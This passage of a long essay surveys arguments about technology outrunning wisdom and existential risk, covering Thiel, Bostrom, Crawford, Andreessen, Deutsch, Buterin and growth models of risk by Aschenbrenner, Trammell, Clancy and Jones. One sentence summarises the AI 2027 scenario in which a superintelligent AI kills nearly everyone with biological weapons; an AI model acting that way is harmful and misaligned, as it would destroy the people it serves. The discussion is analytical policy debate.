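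A commenter, Taymon, thought the question had no general answer and should be settled separately for each policy. Taymon was also sceptical of public opinion, citing a poll in which nearly 70 per cent of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. As a case of technocrats being right, Taymon cited William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade. This example is weak, because hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the trade in 1792 and Parliament did not abolish it until 1807.

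In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons go further and question whether justice requires democracy. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to, and he thought they would insist on an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also want every earlier generation to have kept existential risk low, and that democracy may be bad at this. Most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to think carefully about it, while politicians seeking re-election favour short-term benefits.

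Porter and Gibbons recommend experimenting with several other political systems, though they do not claim to know that any of them would do better. Examples are epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more political power, and lottocracy, which chooses decision-makers by lot. They would allow only systems that protect the other basic liberties. They say that existential risk is a significant reason not to require democracy, but that other reasons might outweigh it.

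The experiments would be hard to judge because nobody can wait for an extinction to see which system prevents it. Porter and Gibbons would instead compare how well each system handles complex, long-term problems in general. An experiment that took the vote away from some people might also be hard to end, since those people could no longer vote to get it back.

Lottocracy is the least worrying of these alternatives, and it is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, because organisers usually choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot. Porter and Gibbons class lottocracy as non-democratic because it abolishes elections. Cremer and Kemp see assemblies as a way to make decisions more democratic, and they would keep the public's right to approve the result. That seems better, because the assembly has time to study the problem and the public can still reject its decision.

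### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, makes the charge of domination in religious terms. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, starting in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), based on recordings, reports that he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In Thiel's account, this figure would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He called Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for a world government to stop science.

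Thiel had explained his objection to Bostrom more fully in an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. He thought that a world state strong enough to control AI would have to monitor every keystroke, and he compared it to an East Germany that nobody could escape. He granted that the technologies were dangerous but thought it even more dangerous to stop developing them, because a society without growth would become nastier and more totalitarian. He wanted people to look for an alternative to both catastrophe and world government.

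Thiel partly misdescribes Bostrom, who rejects a general halt to science. Thiel also said Bostrom's solution would force people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom does discuss changing people's motives, but expects little from it.

Thiel concluded that people should worry more about tyranny than about catastrophe because nobody worries about tyranny. But neglecting a danger does not make it more probable, and tyranny is not especially neglected. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom discusses the risk of totalitarianism in the paper that Thiel attacks.

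Emergency powers provide better evidence than prophecy for the secular part of Thiel's warning. Governments have used fear to gain power that they then kept, both when the danger was real and when they exaggerated it. A warning that helps someone gain power may therefore still be true.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and that Palantir's business depends on light oversight. He also objects that the theory closes off debate, because nobody can discuss a particular rule on its merits if regulators are serving the Antichrist. In this respect, Thiel's theory is harder to test than Bostrom's, because any warning of catastrophe, true or false, fits what Thiel says the Antichrist's helpers will do.

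### Precision and domination

Bostrom answers much of the complaint that the gap is vague. He names the missing capacities, and people can at least partly check whether a state has them, for example by asking whether the police could stop someone from making a nerve agent at home, or whether governments could enforce a ban on a weapon that each of them wants. He also makes clear what would close the gap, which Sagan and Ord never do for a gap in wisdom.

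The hypothesis as a whole is hard to test. It concerns some future level of technology, so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. Narrower claims, such as estimates of how many people have the skills and materials to make a dangerous pathogen, are easier to check.

The charge of domination becomes stronger because someone would have to run a worldwide surveillance system. A system that can reliably stop what 99 per cent of people oppose can also stop what 51 per cent oppose, or what only the ruler opposes. But any policy of restraining technology until people are wiser would also need enforcement, which the word "wisdom" makes easy to overlook.

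Bostrom's typology also helps people object to particular powers. Inspectors at weapons sites could do much to prevent a first strike, and taxes on emissions could prevent the worse version of global warming. Neither requires cameras around people's necks. The case for those cameras depends on weapons so easy to make that only watching everyone would stop them.

People who care mainly about existential risk have a further reason to hesitate. Suppose a surveillance system removed a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, but brought a 1 per cent chance of permanent world tyranny. It would save about 120 million lives in expectation, so many people might accept it. But humanity could recover from the disaster and not from the tyranny, so the system would increase existential risk. To defend it on existential grounds, a proponent would need the stricter version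 of the hypothesis, which Bostrom sets aside, and would have to show that humanity's whole future is in more danger without the system than with it.

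## The techno-optimist reply: new technology solves the problems that technology makes

Nobody would need to restrain technology, or watch everyone who used it, if new inventions reliably removed the dangers that old ones created. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer who writes about the history of technology, argued for something close to this in a 2020 written debate with the philosopher John K. Davis. But he also agreed with Davis that "we're becoming more powerful but not more wise".

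### The debate between Davis and Crawford

The website Pairagraph, which hosts exchanges of four short essays between two writers, published the debate. Crawford and Davis (2020), in *Is technology actually making things better*, took turns as follows:

1. Davis argued that technology was increasing people's power but not their wisdom. To overcome the problems it created, they would have to pursue the common good instead of selfish and short-term gains.
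2. Crawford accepted that the risks were serious but said that one must also count the benefits, including the risks that technology has reduced. He reprinted his conclusion on his blog, in The Roots of Progress' *A dialogue with Dr. John K. Davis*. In it, he imagines a medieval peasant who has lost his crops to blight, his home to war and his infant to cholera, and who would gladly change places with anyone alive today.
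3. Davis granted that technology had probably been a net benefit so far, but said that this might not continue. He thought technology could solve some of the problems but not the main one, which was people's "biologically limited capacity for altruism, cooperation, and long-range prudence".
4. Crawford agreed again that there was a gap, but blamed philosophy for failing to supply wisdom, not technology for supplying power. In The Roots of Progress' *The growing gap between our power and our wisdom*, he complains that Davis, a professional philosopher, had offered no way to make people wiser. He called this defeatism.

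Crawford's complaint is a fair request for a remedy, but it doesn't refute the claim that technology has outrun wisdom, which could be true even if no one knew what to do about it. The danger is also equally large whether technology ran ahead or philosophy fell behind.

Davis's point about biology is a stronger objection to Crawford, because better philosophy would not help much if evolution had fixed how far people can cooperate. But people with the same biology have lived in both small bands and large countries with courts, taxes and pensions. Institutions can evidently produce a good deal of cooperation and prudence without changing anyone's genes, though Davis could still be right that they cannot produce enough.

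Techno-optimists often run together three claims that need separate tests:

- Technology has done more good than harm.
- Every harm has a technical remedy.
- Wisdom is itself a kind of knowledge, and grows as knowledge grows.

Davis accepted that technology had done more good than harm and still thought humanity was in danger.

### What a good record can prove

Crawford is right about the record. Around 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. (Cholera did not reach western Europe until the 1830s, but other infections killed plenty of medieval infants.)

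The record is much less useful for predicting irreversible disasters. Suppose a civilization makes a hundred inventions, each of which is very beneficial but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. It has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Any historians who look back on all hundred will belong to a civilization that survived, so they will see a hundred successes and no fatal failures, just as they would if the inventions had been perfectly safe.

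The historians could still learn something from smaller disasters and near misses. If reactors often leaked or submarine crews often came close to firing nuclear torpedoes, the historians would have reason to think that worse accidents were possible. Falling deaths from famine and infection are good evidence about those dangers but little evidence about nuclear war.

Crawford also wanted to count the risks that technology has reduced. Some are existential, since a telescope and a rocket might one day stop an asteroid. But on Ord's estimates, the total risk this century is more than 1,600 times the risk from nature, so protection from nature could offset only a tiny part of the danger. A techno-optimist has to argue either that Ord's total is far too high or that technology will also reduce the risks it creates.

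### Whether every harm has a technical remedy

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. He supports this with a list of problems and the inventions people made to solve them: the Green Revolution (the high-yield farming that spread from the 1960s) for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation, and vaccines for pandemics.

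None of these problems came mainly from technology, so the list is poor evidence that new technology solves the problems that technology makes. Most of them were also very old. People had lived with darkness and cold for hundreds of thousands of years, and their survival as a species didn't depend on whether the light bulb arrived in 1879 or 1979. But a remedy for a new danger that could do irreversible harm has to arrive before the harm is done.

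Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, and by the end of that month the disease had killed at least 1.8 million people. The vaccines arrived far faster than earlier ones had, and they saved millions of lives. The same speed would have been much too slow against a virus that spread as quickly and killed most of the people it infected.

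Andreessen discusses one problem that technology made, carbon emissions, and proposes nuclear fission as the answer. He notes that President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000, and that the country did not build them. If Andreessen is right about fission, the United States has had the remedy for half a century and has made limited use of it. In that case, the country lacked public agreement, which is closer to what Davis meant by wisdom than to an invention.

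The word "material" narrows the claim further. A government's decision to launch missiles is not obviously a material problem. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but many of the dangers on Ord's and Bostrom's lists come from rivalry between states or from people who want to do harm.

Andreessen also says that a sixty-year campaign has sought to demoralize society with slogans such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Even if the fear of extinction is demoralizing, that doesn't make extinction less likely. He attacks the precautionary principle, by which he means forbidding things until someone has proved them safe, and says it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire. This is a good objection to applying such a rule to everything, but not to applying a stricter standard to the few technologies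 that could kill everyone.

### The ozone layer

Sagan used CFCs as evidence for the wisdom gap, because people took so long to discover the danger. Techno-optimists can use them too, since people found substitutes and the ozone layer is recovering. The order of events helps to separate what technology did from what agreement did:

- **1928.** Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, developed a CFC as a refrigerant. It replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked.
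- **1974.** The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.
- **1978.** The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans.
- **1985.** Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".
- **1987.** Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.
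- **1990 to 1992.** Governments tightened the treaty until it required industrialised countries to stop making CFCs by 1996. During the same years, chemical companies began to produce the main replacement for refrigerators and car air conditioners, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), on a large scale.
- **2016.** Governments agreed to cut the use of HFCs as well, because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

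Technology was essential at the start. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, using a very sensitive detector he had invented. Without measurements like his, the danger might have gone unnoticed for much longer. After that, agreement mattered more than technology. Spray can manufacturers already had other propellants and simple pumps, and some switched as consumers turned against CFCs, but it took a ban to make nearly all of them change.

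In refrigeration, the treaty came before substitutes for CFCs were on the market. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The alternatives cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 the company said it could supply substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them, and the treaty created that market. But the prospect of substitutes also made the treaty easier to sign, since no government had to ask its citizens to give up refrigerators.

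The ozone layer is recovering because people have almost stopped releasing CFCs, not because an invention has repaired the damage. The most common CFCs stay in the air for about fifty to a hundred years, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

The timing was also partly luck. Molina and Rowland made their discovery forty-six years after Midgley's invention, which turned out to be soon enough. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had developed similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

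The CFC case supports Sagan's point about foresight and the techno-optimists' point about repair, but the repair required a treaty. That treaty was easier to reach than most because a few companies made most of the CFCs, the replacements were affordable, and no country thought its security depended on CFCs.

### Deutsch: wisdom as knowledge

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, goes deeper than Andreessen because his argument covers politics and morality as well as material problems. Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

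1. If the laws of physics permit something, such as curing a disease, only not knowing how can make it technologically impossible.
2. The laws of physics do not make any evil permanently unavoidable.
3. Nothing fundamental limits how much knowledge people can create.
4. People can therefore solve any particular problem, given time. When they fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time".

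In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that war, like every other evil, is due to a lack of knowledge. He grants that this principle would be false if there were no objective progress in morality. His earlier essay *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts* (2002) defends the possibility of such progress and rejects the view that morality lies outside the domain of reason.

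If Deutsch is right, Davis and Crawford were wrong to treat power and wisdom as different in kind. Knowing how to settle a border dispute would be knowledge in the same sense as knowing how to build a missile. The biological limits Davis cites would matter less, because people can use knowledge to make up for weak natural abilities, as when they write down a sum they cannot do in their heads. Deutsch thinks the most important knowledge in a society's institutions is how to detect and correct errors.

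But one can restate the wisdom gap in Deutsch's terms. Knowledge grows faster in some fields than in others, so people might learn to make a deadly virus before they learn to stop one or to govern the laboratories that could make it. Deutsch's phrase "in time" allows for this. Error correction also works only if somebody survives the error. In the same chapter, he says that the harm from an innovation is always finite unless it destroys the growth of knowledge itself, which human extinction would presumably do.

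In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch told the podcaster Sam Harris that civilization and the species can survive, but that nobody can guarantee they will. This is compatible with Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of catastrophe, though Deutsch would object to the number. He thinks the future depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so estimating its probabilities is a form of prophecy. He points out that people supported the Moon landings before anyone could say how likely they were to succeed. If this objection rules out Ord's estimate, it also rules out any confident estimate that the risk is low.

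Deutsch illustrates optimism with an old story. A king condemns a man to death, and the man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The man explains that within a year the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires him for staying open to solutions he cannot yet imagine. But the prisoner was going to die anyway, so the bargain could only help him, whereas a society that develops a very dangerous technology can lose a future it already has.

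Deutsch distinguishes his view from "blind optimism", proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes would not happen, and from "blind pessimism", avoiding everything not known to be safe. Andreessen quotes Deutsch and lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. But Andreessen sounds like Deutsch's blind optimist when he says that he believes in "not Apocalypse" and would tell fearful people that their fears are unwarranted.

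Ogburn's compensation case suggests that not every failure comes from ignorance, since conflicting interests did more than ignorance to delay that reform. Deutsch could answer that the opponents lacked moral knowledge, or that the reformers did not know how to persuade them. But the same kind of answer could be given for any failure, so "insufficient knowledge" is as hard to test as "insufficient wisdom".

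Deutsch (2015) debated the astrophysicist Martin Rees in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, which is close to the claim that technology has outrun wisdom. In the ozone case, governments learned how to write an environmental treaty that worked, which supports Deutsch. Slow progress on carbon emissions supports Rees, because ignorance of the causes is now a small part of the problem.

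### Crawford's later position

Crawford developed his views in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays he wrote between 2024 and October 2025. MIT Press is to publish a revised version, which he expects in early 2027, according to *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*. The Roots of Progress Institute, his organization, defines techno-humanism in its announcement of the book, also titled *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, as the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, rather than good in themselves.

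The book disagrees with Andreessen about remedies. Crawford, in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, rejects the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Some solutions come from law, education or culture, and many come from a mixture. Seat belts and air bags made roads safer, but so did driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving. He prefers "solutionism", which means looking for problems at the first hint of trouble and working hard to solve them.

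One of his examples is electricity, which people welcomed partly because it would replace candles and oil lamps, but which at first made fires more common. By the early 1890s, insurers had traced the losses to bad wiring and badly made appliances. They paid for a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, which bent and soaked wires and heated steel columns under heavy loads. It also bought products in shops to check that manufacturers were not sending in special samples. One cheap toaster caught fire after six minutes. By 1923 the laboratories had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance.

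Another example is the catalytic converter, which reduces the exhaust gases that cause smog. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had helped to develop modern oil refining, demonstrated a device for cleaning exhaust. Carmakers adopted converters as standard equipment only in 1975, when American law required much lower emissions. The delay was also technical, because early designs clogged or fell apart and engineers had to find catalysts that lasted. As with CFCs, the rule created the demand and engineers met it. By the early 1980s, new cars emitted 96 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than cars of the 1960s, and 76 per cent less nitrogen oxide.

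Drug safety also needed both. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed over a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to test drugs before selling them. But the law did not specify how to test a drug properly. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working that out, including how many rats and dogs to use, and published their guidelines in 1959.

In each of these cases, people learned from fires, poisonings or foul air that had already done harm. Crawford knows this but replies that people now look for dangers earlier. Early cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, and in 1913 each vehicle was about twenty times as likely to be involved in a death as today. By contrast, companies tested self-driving cars extensively before offering rides to the public. In his best example, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms paused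 the experiments that worried them, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules before anyone was hurt.

This is the right kind of evidence, because the precaution came before the harm. It is also a favourable case, because few laboratories could do the work, the scientists largely trusted each other, and nobody yet risked losing a fortune or a war by waiting.

Crawford's account of progress as a chain of problems and solutions has the same limitation, since the chain continues only as long as people can solve each new problem. He says to ask whether a new problem is better than the old one, and whether people can solve it in turn. CFCs were probably a better problem than leaking ammonia, and HFCs are a better problem than CFCs. But in *Draft for comment*, an early version of an essay on safety, he acknowledges that possible existential threats from technologies such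 as AI and genetic engineering are among the best arguments against a "naive or heedless approach to progress".

Crawford also says that safety is part of progress, and that delaying new drugs to test them did not slow progress. By that reasoning, delaying a technology that might kill everyone could count as progress too. His disagreement with people who believe in the wisdom gap is then mostly about which delays are justified. He sets fairly narrow limits in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an exchange with the magazine editor Clara Collier. He supports testing AI models before release and preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks, but opposes licences for large computing clusters and any agency that would demand proof of safety.

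In the same exchange he warns against complacent optimism, the assumption that progress is automatic or automatically good. He wants people to work for a better future and solve whatever problems arise. That requires foresight and a willingness to act together, which Ord would count as part of wisdom.

### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle position in "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 essay published a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology has been enormously good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thought that its direction matters as much as its speed, and that markets will not reliably lead to a good one. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized,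 democratic or differential.

Examples of defensive technology include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, software that is much harder to break into, and tools that help people spot false information. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin put more weight on freedom. If ordinary people can protect themselves cheaply, a society has less need for a central authority to watch everyone and decide whom to trust. Defensive technology would then reduce the danger without anyone having to judge who is wise.

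In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and AI, gives a reason to think that the order of inventions matters. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Whether a discovery is such a recipe depends partly on what people already have. A new pathogen might devastate one population but barely affect another that is immune. Long-range missiles would have been less dangerous if an effective shield had come first.

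But Nielsen thinks that some recipes might defeat any defence. His extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible, though he finds self-copying machines that consume their surroundings more plausible. The only protection against such a recipe would be to keep people from discovering it, which Buterin's approach was meant to make unnecessary.

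It can also be hard to tell defence from attack, especially with general tools such as AI. A system that finds flaws in software can help someone either repair them or exploit them. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that helpful and dangerous techniques are too closely entangled for anyone ever to "separate the lions from the lambs". This is too strong, because some protective technologies, such as air filters, would be hard to turn into weapons.

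People can also misjudge which danger will come first. Collier recalls that Bostrom, when he introduced differential development, thought humanity might need to build advanced AI sooner to protect itself from tiny self-replicating machines. Many people now worry more about the AI. Crawford agrees that society can and should steer technology, but complains that he hears far more support for the principle than detailed analysis of what to do in particular fields. He thinks that without such analysis, the principle easily turns into a general call to slow down. Both support several specific projects, including monitoring sewage for new viruses, screening orders for synthetic DNA and using a form of ultraviolet light to kill germs in indoor air.

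Buterin revised his position in January 2025, in "d/acc: one year later". He thought that AI far more capable than humans might arrive within several years, possibly before the defences were ready. People might therefore have to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. He suggested first making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. In case that proved too weak, he also proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. The bodies would have to approve all of the chips or none, so they could not favour one country or company.

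In July 2025 he defended the hopeful side of his view in a reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario gives its leading AI great powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that a world that could cure most diseases should also be much better at stopping an engineered one. He still preferred slower progress towards superintelligence, because it would leave more time to build those defences.

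Buterin's proposals answer the deadline problem more directly than Andreessen's or Deutsch's arguments do, but they bring back the need for agreement. Governments would have to require the special chips everywhere, and the bodies that approved them would have to recognise a real emergency and resist pressure to ignore it.

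## Growth models: whether richer societies buy enough safety

Economists have formalized the optimists' reply in models that don't require anyone to become wiser. In these models, as people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, so survival becomes relatively more valuable. They spend a growing share of their income on safety, and existential risk rises at first and then falls. Thorstad, who finds the appeal to wisdom weak, considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

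### Aschenbrenner's model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, built the model while he was at Columbia University. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into two sectors. One makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, such as laboratory protection and locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The risk of an existential catastrophe each year is

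δ = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

where

- *C* is the world's total consumption,
- *H* is its total output of safety goods,
- *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises risk,
- *β* (beta) measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and
- *k* is a constant that sets the overall level.

Suppose ε is 1 and β is 0.5. If consumption and safety output both double, risk is multiplied by 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41. To hold risk steady when consumption doubles, the world needs four times as much safety output, because the square root of four is two. If consumption doubles again, the world needs sixteen times the original safety output.

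If ε is larger than β, a society that spends a fixed share of its income on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows. Aschenbrenner thinks ε probably is larger, because output and existential risk both seem to have risen over the past century, even though the share spent on safety seems to have risen too. He says he found no good data on that spending.

The way out depends on a third number, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the benefit they get from an extra dollar to about a third. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption does, so people want to spend a rising share of their income on staying alive, even if they are impatient and ignore future generations. Studies of asset prices and working hours mostly put γ above 1.

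Aschenbrenner simulated such an economy, starting from a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year and with 95 per cent of workers making consumption goods. Risk keeps rising for some time, then falls as workers and scientists move into safety. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution. Faster growth brings both the dangerous years and the decline sooner. Aschenbrenner concludes that faster growth lowers the overall chance of catastrophe, in a 2020 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020).

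The same equations allow for certain doom. In the example with ε at 1 and β at 0.5, if population grows by 1 per cent a year while consumption per person stays fixed, total consumption grows by 1 per cent and safety output has to grow by 2 per cent to hold risk steady. If nearly everyone worked on safety, the extra people would supply 1 percentage point of that growth and new ideas would have to supply the rest. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that population growth of 1 per cent eventually raises output per person by 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, through the ideas that extra researchers have. Risk rises forever at the low end of that range, but people can bring it down at the high end. He thinks recent evidence of diminishing returns to research favours the low end. He sets the low-end case aside partly because no policy could change its long-run outcome.

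### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that most pessimists do not blame consumption. Climate change gets worse as people burn more fuel, but the danger from engineered pathogens depends on what biologists know how to do. Aschenbrenner's result might not hold if technology replaced consumption in the equation, because both sectors use technology.

He also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. With present technology, extra workers could stockpile food against an asteroid strike but could not stop a large asteroid. That would take a machine that can change an asteroid's course, and such a machine could also steer one towards the Earth. Ord and other pessimists oppose research on deflection because they expect mining and military uses to add more risk than the technology removes.

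Asteroids are an unusually favourable example for Thorstad. The natural risk is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit, which is not true of air filters or sewage monitoring. But to prepare vaccines, some biologists study how viruses could become more dangerous, and that work does carry the kind of risk he describes.

Finally, he objects that Aschenbrenner assumes society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety. The model allows for impatience, but not for short election cycles, people's misjudgement of rare dangers, or countries that leave others to pay for safety.

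### The version with Philip Trammell

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later replaced the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop the two sectors and write the yearly risk as

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and *x* is the fraction of that maximum it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β now measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

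This answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption, since technology now raises risk directly. It only partly answers the asteroid objection. *A* covers everything people invent, so α includes the dangers of safety technology. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always lower its risk by freezing consumption and putting all further growth into safety. The asteroid example is a reason to doubt this assumption. If it is false, they say, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

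Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an argument for speed that does not depend on wealth. If danger comes from having a technology, as with missiles that are ready to launch, then a society that moves on faster spends less time exposed to it. A society that stops at any level of technology with some risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would go wrong.

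This argument fails if the danger comes from the act of inventing. Drawing ten balls from Bostrom's urn is equally risky whether it takes a year or a century, and refusing to draw is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress can increase the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes this less likely, but they call the overall effect ambiguous.

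In their simulation, the risk today is again 0.1 per cent a year, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would remove about 2.6 per cent of the total risk still ahead, raising the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk by 3 per cent in every future year would help slightly more.

They do not answer the objection about optimal allocation, because they still assume that policy is optimal, which they list among the paper's limitations. They also say that their results do not support opposition to strict rules on using dangerous technology, and name Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of such opposition. In their model, much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

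### Forecasts in place of assumed curves

Matt Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studies a narrower question in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He asks whether a donor should speed up science if science will also help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimates the gains in income and health from faster science, then subtracts the harm from reaching the dangerous period sooner. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

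For the dangers he uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were specialists in the risks concerned. They made forecasts alone, debated within their own group, then debated with the other group, and could revise their answers at each stage. Their final median forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years were:

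| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy finds that if extinction is impossible, speeding up science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year. That is about 12 million extra deaths, more than the World Health Organization estimates COVID-19 caused in either 2020 or 2021. The tournament's forecasts imply far fewer deaths from these dangers.

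The possibility of extinction can reverse this conclusion. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, in one version of his model, speeding up science is not worthwhile if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is low, since the future is worth four centuries of present welfare even in Thorstad's simple model with a risk of 20 per cent per century. With the superforecasters' figures, speeding up science remains worthwhile unless the future is worth vastly more.

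Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their good record is some reason to trust them, but it comes from questions settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The specialists know more biology, though people who already fear engineered pandemics may be more likely to study them. Clancy's calculation makes the disagreement precise, but a donor still has to decide which group to believe.

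### Jones on artificial intelligence

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose earlier work Aschenbrenner built on, reached a more cautious result about AI. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow extremely fast but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the world.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction each year, and a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. People should then continue using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent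 and a total risk of about 4 per cent.

The optimists need γ to be above 1 so that richer people will buy safety, but a high γ also makes greater wealth a poor reason to risk extinction. Jones finds an exception if AI extends life. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, so people might accept much more danger to get them.

Jones differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly because he assumes that stopping AI ends the danger. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025) object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce risk by bringing protective inventions and more spending on safety. They conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high", though growing faster than that would still add risk.

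Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides (2025) list further conditions on their argument for faster AI. AI must speed up technology across the board. The danger must come mainly from existing technology, or at least not grow much faster than the pace of invention. Policymakers must balance consumption and safety optimally. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the 2024 paper, mentions the need for good regulation but ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper does not support that warning unless these conditions hold.

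### Whether optimal policy requires wisdom

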